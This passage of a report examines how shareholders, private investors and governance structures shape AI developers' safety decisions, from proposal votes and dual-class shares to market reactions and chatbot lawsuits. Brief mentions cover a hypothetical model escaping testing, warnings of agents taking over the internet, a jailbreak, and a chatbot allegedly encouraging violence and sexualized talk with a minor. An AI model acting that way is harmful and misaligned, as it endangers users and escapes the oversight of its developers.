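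According to Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation*, the misinformation proposal's sponsors warned of an "existential threat" to generative AI as a business, because lawsuits and new rules over false output could endanger the technology.

The low support for AI proposals is weak evidence about how shareholders would vote on outside testing or containment. A well-drafted request for either could win more support than a request for a report on water, because an escaped model could cost the company far more. It could also win less, because it might delay a product, while most requests so far have been for reports that cost very little.

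Child safety is on Hong's list and was on Meta's ballot in 2026, so shareholders have had more chances to vote on harm to users. But a child safety vote can cover anything from messages sent by strangers to the design of a companion chatbot, so it is weak evidence of shareholders' views on chatbots alone.

### What companies conceded

The Alphabet proposal that came closest to addressing severe risk asked the board to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian group, filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, and it won 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Glass Lewis suggests that shareholders were reluctant to override the board without a clear problem to fix, and may have worried that audit committees already had too much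 to do.

A lawsuit explains Alphabet's new board committee on risk and compliance better than a shareholder proposal does, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts the committee as the one change attributable to a proposal. Pension funds that held Alphabet shares had sued its directors for exposing the company to antitrust penalties. In 2025 Alphabet settled by promising $500 million of compliance reforms over ten years, including the separate committee. The committee met once that year, and nothing about its creation shows that Alphabet now tests its models more carefully.

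Microsoft's shareholders have been more willing to support critical proposals. In 2025, more than 26% backed a proposal for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers, including armies, from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). More than 27% backed a related proposal about data centers in countries such as Saudi Arabia.

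Press reports led Microsoft to review the Israeli military's use of its cloud, and the review confirmed that the military had stored mass surveillance data there. Microsoft published the promised summary of its findings in June 2026, after the shareholder vote. The investors say the summary is vague about methods and doesn't mention remedies. Reporters and employees had raised the issue before the vote, so the vote was at most one of several pressures on Microsoft.

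The investors filed the proposal again for the meeting on December 8, 2026. Its 56 sponsors, led by an order of Catholic sisters, own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million for the previous year's sponsors.

Governments have obtained more than shareholders have, with less effort. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that the leading AI companies agreed at a White House meeting in September 2026 to internal risk reviews, outside audits and independent review by their boards of the auditors' reports. Alphabet was one of those companies, and less than four months earlier its shareholders had overwhelmingly rejected a much smaller change in how its board oversees AI.

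### How 96% support becomes 31%

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. Insiders own nearly all of Class B, which makes up 6.9% of the shares and has 58.9% of the votes. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of the votes.

In June 2026 shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. They cast 3.85 billion votes for it and 8.50 billion against, so it won 31%. Class B has 8.36 billion votes. If its holders cast them all against the proposal, everyone else cast only about 0.15 billion votes against. Including abstentions, the other shareholders cast about 4.01 billion votes, so their support was:

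3.85 ÷ 4.01 = 96%

This is an estimate, because Alphabet doesn't publish results by class. Directors and executives own 92.2% of Class B, and the other Class B holders may have voted differently. Even if all of those holders voted for the proposal, support among Class A shareholders was still about 80%.

The same calculation gives much lower figures for the AI proposals.

| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Official result | Estimated support without Class B |
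| --- | --- | --- |
| One share, one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Climate goals and data centers | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Governance of user and cloud data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimates in the last column are upper limits, because if any Class B holders abstained or voted yes, support among the other shareholders was lower. Even at these upper limits, every AI proposal would have failed with the founders' votes excluded. Abolishing the ten-vote shares would make a successful safety campaign possible at Alphabet, but the campaign would still have to win over large investors who have so far voted no.

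Meta's founder controls 60.8% of the votes. In 2026, a proposal there to give each share one vote received 26.5% of the vote. Other shareholders had at most 39.2% of the votes, so at least two-thirds of the votes they cast were in favor. At Palantir, a data-analysis company, 56% of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights assessment, according to one of the groups behind the Microsoft proposal.

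When controlling shareholders outvote a majority of the other investors, the result may still embarrass the company or give legislators an argument. In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and Norway's oil fund supported them (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). They could draw public attention to the issue but could not outvote Page and Brin.

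### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides voting power differently. Its filing and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe five share classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
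| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

Classes E, F and T carry no right to profits. The founders also own roughly 240 million Class A shares each, or about a tenth of the company in total. They could give away nearly all of these and still control general votes through the Class F share.

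The founders' control depends on most of them agreeing how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes split in the same proportion as the public's. For example, if the founders were deadlocked and public investors voted 70% in favor of a proposal on outside testing, 70% of the Class F votes would also go to the proposal, and it would pass. If the founders agreed to oppose it, it could get no more than 49.9%, even with every other vote in favor. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

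The board runs the company on most matters, and the trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five seats are filled. The current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will take control once enough founders have left.

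Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law allows shareholders of a listed company to sue over this duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many pension funds could meet that requirement. But courts defer to directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a reasonable person could accept, so a lawsuit over how long Anthropic should test a model would be hard to win.

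Business partners with no votes can still influence a developer by attaching terms to the money or computing power they supply. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google had agreed to offer Anthropic another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and that $10 billion of that remained after Google bought shares in November.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX gives outside shareholders even less power. Sen, Kerber and McGee reported for Reuters in May 2026 that Elon Musk owned 42.5% of the company's equity and held 83.8% of its votes before it listed. *‘It’s crazy’* (Tully, 2026) puts his share of the votes at 79% under the structure SpaceX planned for its listing. Only holders of the shares that carry ten votes each can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he controls most of those shares.

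SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and applies the state's limit on who can file proposals. A large pension fund can easily meet the $1 million minimum shareholding, but many of the individuals and small religious orders that file proposals elsewhere can't.

Shareholders must also take claims to private arbitration and can't join a class action. To sue directors on the company's behalf, as the pension funds did at Alphabet, an investor must own 3% of the shares, worth $45 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Tully points out that probably only Musk owns that much, and he would normally be one of the people being sued.

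On May 13, 2026, CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City, who together manage over $1 trillion, publicly wrote to Musk to object to these terms, which they had learned about from press reports. They called the structure the most favorable to management that any company had brought to the US market at such a scale. They objected before SpaceX raised new money, when a refusal to invest should have mattered most. A week later, SpaceX published its registration statement with every term they had criticized, and the offering went ahead.

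OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that investors fund. At the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the corporation and Microsoft about 27%, though later funding rounds have presumably reduced both stakes.

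The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the foundation can stop a model's release. These are stronger formal powers than any shareholder proposal has requested. But after the restructuring, the foundation's and corporation's boards had mostly the same members, so the foundation's directors would often have to overrule decisions they had made as directors of the corporation. If OpenAI needs more money before it goes public, new investors will have some bargaining power over these arrangements.

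### Protection from shareholders, or from criticism

Founders who want to spend money on safety have good reason to limit shareholders' power, since shareholders may interfere as BP's did with its planned cuts in oil production. If Anthropic held back a model for six months while a rival's sales rose sharply, a hedge fund could nominate new directors who promised to release the model. The fund might win at a company with ordinary shares, but it would lose at Anthropic as long as the founders and trustees supported the delay.

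The same votes would protect the founders if they decided to release a dangerous model early. Their control makes the company safer only if they are more cautious than the shareholders they outvote, and nobody can guarantee they will stay that way for decades. Anthropic's trust is meant to reduce this risk, but SpaceX gives Musk at least as much protection from shareholders without a comparable trust. Joel Shulman, whose firm manages a fund that owns SpaceX shares, told Reuters he would rather have Musk in control because of his record of building companies. That record is a reason to trust Musk with investors' money, but it doesn't show he would hold back a profitable model.

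The voting model described earlier implies that if founders and small shareholders are equally altruistic, founder control makes a company less cautious, because founders would lose more money from caution. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should make them less concerned about their own losses, though they may still want the shares they donate to be worth more.

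Bruce Herbert, the head of an investment firm that has challenged Musk at Tesla, criticized SpaceX's terms, telling Reuters that they close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door" all at once. An investor who can't sue has a harder time obtaining internal documents, and one who can't file a proposal loses a way to make the board answer in public. Outside shareholders might therefore learn of a serious safety problem in SpaceX's AI business later than shareholders of Alphabet or Microsoft would learn of one at their companies.

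Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, argues that SpaceX disclosed its terms, that Texas law permits them, and that investors who dislike them can refuse to buy or demand a lower price. Chatman accepts that investors don't always have this choice, because index funds and many pension funds will own any company large enough to join the main stock indexes, whether or not they approve of its terms.

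Investors haven't had much financial reason to avoid companies with unequal voting rights either. Lichtenberg cites data from the economist Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves performance, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control. But funds that avoided companies with more than one share class would have missed high returns, which makes a large boycott over voting rights unlikely.

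### The rule that puts proposals on the ballot

Rule 14a-8, which the SEC adopted in 1942, lets American shareholders put proposals to a vote cheaply. It requires a company to print a qualifying proposal in its proxy materials, the documents and voting card it sends shareholders before a meeting. Without the rule, a shareholder might have to send a separate card to millions of people, or present the proposal at a meeting after most of them had already voted.

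A company can leave out a proposal on certain grounds, for example because it interferes with ordinary business. Companies used to ask SEC staff first whether the staff would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the 2026 season, so companies had to decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit.

| Amazon | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
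| Proposals it sought to exclude | 12 | 7 |
| SEC staff agreed to exclusion | 5 | Staff didn't review |
| Sponsor withdrew the proposal | 3 | Not reported |
| Proposal went to a vote | 4 | 0 |

Glass Lewis concludes that the lack of review had a significant effect on Amazon's ballot. If a third of the seven proposals had survived review, as a third did in 2025, shareholders would have voted on two more. The numbers are small, and some of the seven might have failed a review anyway. Not all companies took advantage of the change. Alphabet sought to exclude only one proposal in each year, and Meta sought to exclude two in 2025 and none in 2026.

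On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own documents would then determine which proposals reach the ballot. The SEC's main argument, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that Congress never gave it the authority to make such a rule. It also argues that the rule forces it to judge questions of state law, has discouraged states and companies from developing their own systems, and has become an unintended way to influence companies.

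The SEC estimates that abolishing the shareholder proposal rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals in 2026 cost it about $490,000, roughly what it earned in two minutes in 2025. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research in which companies' shares rose by an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. That research covers votes on matters such as shareholders' rights, so it doesn't show that reports on AI would raise a company's value.

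Opponents also fear what would replace the rule. McRitchie points out that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. Investors told Webb and Gambetta (*SEC shareholder proposal changes*, 2026) that states might compete to attract companies by restricting proposals, as Texas has.

A second change would affect proposals that shareholders raise at a meeting without the company's help. Suppose a pension fund presents a motion on AI testing, and the motion isn't on the company's voting card. Most shareholders have already returned their cards, which authorize managers to vote on their behalf. Under the SEC's plan, managers could cast a shareholder's votes against the motion unless that shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. The SEC says this gives shareholders a choice, while McRitchie says it treats silence as consent.

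Conservative and labor groups have both defended the right to file proposals. NLPC obtained an agreement from Microsoft to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). NLPC has filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft's promise is a clear concession to an activist shareholder, but it concerns shareholder rights, not the company's AI.

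The public comment period on the SEC's plan closed on November 20, 2026. The commissioners could take a final vote before the 2027 meetings, but a lawsuit could delay the change. Abolition would matter most at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote and a popular safety proposal could win a majority. It would also weaken private negotiations there, because a company has less reason to make a deal when it can keep the proposal off the ballot.

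### Proposals for 2027

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed AI proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The group is asking the companies how much revenue they earn from AI and how much they would need to earn a competitive return on their spending, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. The group acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks, but these proposals concern financial returns.

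Such a report could improve or worsen safety. If it showed that Meta was earning little on its data centers, shareholders might demand less spending, which would slow the development of larger models. They might instead demand more revenue from existing products, which would give Meta a stronger incentive to keep users talking to its chatbots.

Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 can't file a proposal for its 2027 meeting. Rule 14a-8 requires at least a year's ownership, so they will first qualify in late November 2027. The earliest they could bring a proposal is the 2028 meeting, if the rule still exists.

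## What AI investors have asked for and how markets reacted to safety news

Investors who fund AI developers privately have had more influence over them than shareholders who vote at annual meetings. They have mostly used that influence to protect the value of their stakes, and no large investor appears to have made its funding conditional on how carefully a developer tests its models. In September 2026, when the heads of several developers called for slower progress, their suppliers' shares fell.

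### Sam Altman's return to OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. Most of OpenAI's venture capital investors had bought in that April, in a deal that, according to Fortune (2023), gave them a share of profits but no control.

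Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to reinstate Altman by Sunday. BNN Bloomberg reported that Microsoft would accept his return if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent anything similar. Microsoft had also offered Altman a job, which could have left the other investors with stakes in an empty company. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that some of them considered legal action.

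Thrive had more immediate leverage. It was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from $29 billion in April. The money would have gone to the employees rather than to OpenAI. But Thrive had not yet paid, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*. Employees therefore had a large financial reason to want Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

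Many employees were also loyal to Altman or angry at the board, so it is hard to tell how much the share sale contributed. Still, the episode shows that a secondary sale can put pressure on a company when its employees are the sellers.

The dismissal may not have been over safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. But the investors began pressing for a reversal within two days, when the board had explained almost nothing, so they would probably have done the same if the directors had been worried about a dangerous model.

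### Money tied to a restructuring

OpenAI's later investors wrote their demands into contracts. At the time, OpenAI capped investors' profits. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at stake was more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

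OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, while the safety commitments described earlier came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI's managers wanted the change too, so SoftBank's terms mainly added a deadline to an existing plan.

The contract is still a useful template because it tied a very large payment to a change that anyone could verify. An investor could similarly withhold the second half of its money until a named outside evaluator had tested the developer's newest model.

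The closest precedent for a safety-minded funder gaining formal influence over a leading developer is a 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from advanced AI, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was a small nonprofit then, but by 2024 it was raising $6.6 billion in a single round, and a funder would have needed far more than $30 million to get a board seat.

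### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic insisted on barring their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the final demand (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

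Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of the revenue it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Investors were more worried that the Pentagon would forbid all its contractors to use Claude. Seetharaman, Hu and Dastin reported in *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards* that some investors feared the dispute could devastate the business. Some contacted people they knew in the Trump administration to try to calm the dispute. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, both Anthropic investors, expressed concern in a letter about the Pentagon's decision, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

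Anthropic's biggest backers said nothing publicly under their own names about its dispute with the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that the dispute came up when Amazon's chief executive met the defense secretary. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of Amazon's custom chips.

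Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that investors also disagreed with one another. One recalled a 2023 dinner where Amodei seemed physically distressed while talking about AI's risks. This investor believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them, which is a commercial reason to support limits on their use.

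The investors who contacted the administration were trying to get the government to give way, and the reports do not describe any investor threatening to withhold money from Anthropic. The company raised $65 billion in May while the dispute continued. With so many investors eager to buy its shares, Anthropic could keep a policy that alarmed some of them. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

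In June an investor, Amazon, helped get two Anthropic models withdrawn by going to the government. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The Trump administration then imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut down access to both. Amazon's warning had a quick effect because the government could restrict the models by law.

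### Foundations that bought Anthropic shares

In 2024 the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million. They thought the company's mission fitted their own approach to investing for social benefit, according to Ellmen (2026), in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*.

The purchase gave Anthropic no new money because the seller was FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in Anthropic, and the proceeds went toward paying FTX's creditors. FTX was selling hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic shares, mostly to ordinary financial investors, who would presumably have bought the foundations' portion too. In the terms used earlier, the purchase looks more like value alignment than impact.

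However, Ellmen cites a report that the Anthropic shares the foundations bought have risen 50-fold, which would make them worth about $375 million. If the foundations still own them, each probably has far more than the $2 million of shares needed to sue Anthropic's directors under Delaware law. The foundations could also use their gains to pay for outside testing or safety research, which might do more good than the purchase itself.

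### The sell-off of September 14, 2026

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside monitoring of models during development, industry-wide regulation and international rules. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the internet. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, agreed with him. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown.

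When markets opened on Monday, companies that supply or finance AI computing fell sharply. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported these changes:

| Company | Connection to AI | Change on September 14 | Source |
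| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Choe |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | more than −6% | Sunil |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −6% | The News International |
| Micron | Memory chips | about −5% | The News International |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% | The News International |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | Choe |
| SpaceX | Owner of xAI | −2% | Choe |
| TSMC | Makes chips for Nvidia and others | −1.2% | The News International |
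| Adobe | Software | +5.3% | Choe |
| Intuit | Software | +5.5% | Choe |
| Autodesk | Software | +7.8% | Choe |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell. Technology companies in the index lost 1.67%, while communication services, the group that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

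Several of the companies that pay for AI computing also rose that morning. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although Amazon was down 1.6%. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, gives two explanations from analysts. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson argued that in a slowdown these companies could stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they had, while chipmakers would lose the orders. Dan Ives thought Meta and others could use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

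Luria's explanation fits Alphabet better, because the head of its AI lab had just endorsed the slowdown. Ives's explanation fits Meta, whose chief executive had refused to take part. If Ives is right, investors rewarded Meta partly because its rivals might be more careful, which is the competition problem described earlier.

Other news that day also affected prices. Oil had climbed to nearly $110 a barrel because of war in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. Altman had also said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not list until 2027, which postponed a payday for SoftBank. The delay was itself partly news of restraint, since his reasons included concern about AI safety, according to 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026), a Chinese summary of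 a Reuters report.

### Restraint and danger

A fall in a developer's share price can encourage or discourage safety, depending on its cause. If the shares fall 5% because a model escaped from a test and damaged customers' systems, and investors expect lawsuits and lost sales, managers have a reason to test more carefully. If the shares fall 5% because the developer delayed a model for safety testing, managers have a reason to skip the testing next time.

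Amodei's essay warned that AI was becoming more dangerous and proposed slowing it down. Judging by share prices, investors reacted mainly to the proposal. Shares in Alphabet, Meta and software companies rose, even though an AI system that took over the internet would hurt them at least as much as a maker of memory chips. Software shares had fallen earlier because investors expected AI to take the companies' customers, so a slowdown was good news for them.

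Share prices may be a poor measure of fear of the worst outcomes. An investor who feared that AI would kill everyone would gain nothing by selling shares, because the cash would become as worthless as the shares. Such fears might raise interest rates instead, because people who doubt they have a future save less. The ten-year yield ended the day at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday, but oil prices alone could explain a change that small.

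The losses fell mostly on developers' suppliers, who are also some of their most important investors. Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC all lost value that Monday, and all four bought shares in Anthropic in November, TSMC through a subsidiary. A slowdown would reduce both their chip sales and the value of their shares in developers. They therefore have more reason than a pension fund to want faster development, and Huang's opposition is consistent with this.

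Luria doubted that any slowdown was happening, since no developer had announced a halt to training. Six weeks later, Anthropic's prospectus tied any slowing of its most advanced work to the rest of the industry. The September prices therefore reflect the chance of a collective slowdown and are weak evidence of how investors would treat one company that stopped on its own. That company would lose sales to its rivals, so its shares might fall further than any developer's did in September.

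### How much a day's prices can show

Nvidia's 3.4% fall was not unusual. If its shares typically move twice as far as the market, the S&P 500's decline accounts for about one percentage point of the fall and leaves 2.4 points unexplained. If the unexplained part of Nvidia's daily movement has a standard deviation of 2 points, a fall at least that large would happen by chance on about one trading day in nine. Chip companies in Asia, Europe and America fell together, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although their shares usually move together anyway.

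AI stocks steadied the next day, according to WGAU's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026). They have moved much more on other news. The memory maker Sandisk fell 29% in one week in summer 2026 (Newsday, 2026). After another AI sell-off in November, the data-center company CoreWeave gained 24.7% in a day, according to Choe's *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026). In January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% in a day after the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply.

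Even a fall that the essay clearly caused would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on both how likely investors thought a slowdown was and how much value they expected Nvidia to lose in one. A 3% decline could mean investors saw an extra 10% chance of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, or an extra 30% chance of one that would cut it by 10%. A government considering a mandatory slowdown would need to know which was true.

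Analysts interviewed a week later for *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* (Lim, 2026) expected little near-term effect. Michael Chen of the wealth manager Noah ARK said that competition would make a collective pause difficult, but that investors would watch for outside evaluations and delayed launches. Cusson Leung of KGI Asia thought that forecasts of demand for AI hardware had given too little weight to security and public acceptance. If investors come to agree with Leung, safety news should move prices more.

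Event studies that average over many AI incidents would give better evidence, but few exist, partly for lack of data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no listed shares before June 2026, so share prices don't directly show how investors reacted to their earlier incidents. Alphabet and Meta were listed, but AI incidents rarely matter much to companies of their size.

The best-known exception concerned competition more than harm. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8%, losing about $100 billion in value, after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement. The mistake hurt nobody, but it suggested that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. A fall like that gives a company reason to check its facts, but also to release its next model faster.

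If a typical incident lowers a developer's shares by 1%, and the shares typically move up or down by 2.5% a day for unrelated reasons, then by a rough calculation researchers would need about 50 independent incidents to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They would need about 200 if the effect were 0.5%. They would also have to choose the incidents without looking at prices, because journalists write more about incidents that are followed by a fall.

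Researchers could now run the more useful test by comparing how Anthropic's and SpaceX's shares move after safety failures and after safety delays. If delays lowered the price more than failures did, the stock market would be rewarding carelessness. Researchers would need to follow prices for several months to see whether investors changed their minds after learning what each decision had cost.

### Anthropic's first day of trading

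Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly two months after Amodei's essay. The company sold the shares at $83 in its IPO on November 18. They rose as much as 34% when trading opened the next day and closed at just over $97, up 17%, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. That day, major US indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI, and protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters.

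Investors were willing to own a company whose chief executive had publicly warned of catastrophe, but Anthropic did not ask them in its prospectus to give up much profit to avoid one. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and presented controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his reading, Anthropic also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Buyers could reasonably have expected to own a fast-growing software company with a good reputation for caution.

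The roughly 980 million shares first sold at $83 would have brought in about $14 billion more at the first day's closing price. That is close to the highest estimate given earlier for the cost of a boycott by a tenth of the world's capital. Companies routinely accept this kind of loss to make sure a large offering sells. Since 1980, newly listed American shares have gained close to a fifth on average on their first day. A company that can give up $14 billion this way might not change its safety policy to avoid losing a similar amount to a boycott.

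### What ESG funds own

ESG funds own a great deal of the AI industry. As Ellmen explains, their managers have bought large holdings in technology companies since the early 2000s because the companies paid well, had good relations with local communities and, until recently, caused little climate damage. Data centers have changed that. In polls for the climate news site Heatmap, the share of Americans who would support a data center in their community fell from 43% in August 2025 to 15% a year later. More than 500 municipalities have blocked or restricted construction.

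Sustainable investors are debating whether to own AI companies and, if so, which ones. The case for Anthropic rests on its legal form as a public benefit corporation, its policies on catastrophic risk and its resistance to the Pentagon. The case against the industry includes carbon emissions, social media addiction, lost jobs and doubts about whether people can control AI. These complaints lead to different screens. A fund that excluded developers for their carbon emissions would have to readmit one that bought clean electricity, even if that developer had stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities.

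No major fund appears to have excluded a leading AI developer over the safety of its models. The closest cases concern other conduct. In 2019 S&P Dow Jones Indices dropped Facebook, now Meta, from the ESG version of the S&P 500, largely because of how it handled users' data. Facebook's shares still rose by more than half that year. In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold about $24 million of Palantir shares because it feared the company's work for Israel could contribute to violations of humanitarian law.

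Fund managers would take a large risk by excluding the whole AI industry. If AI companies make up 30% of the market, as in the earlier example, and beat other stocks by ten percentage points in a year, a fund without them trails the market by three points. Clients might tolerate that once, but few of the investors surveyed by Giglio and colleagues chose funds they expected to trail the market even slightly. A fund that replaced one careless developer with more shares in its rivals would take much less risk, and it could promise to buy the developer's shares again once its conduct improved.

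## Manipulative products, lawsuits and the investor's own interest

Even investors who care only about money want a company to stop harming its users if the harm will cost the company more than it brings in. Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to create such costs. Lawsuits give investors much less reason to worry about severe risks, because a catastrophe could do far more damage than any developer could pay for.

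### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create and talk to chatbots that imitate real or fictional people. In 2023 investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The service had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General.

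Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Two Texas families also sued in December, alleging that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

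The company's main safety changes followed this order:

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before August 2024 | Took romantic chatbots off its home page, but was promoting sexualized ones again by October | Google was about to make a deal with the company |
| October 2024 | Directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Gave teenagers a separate, more restricted model | The Texas families sued the same week |
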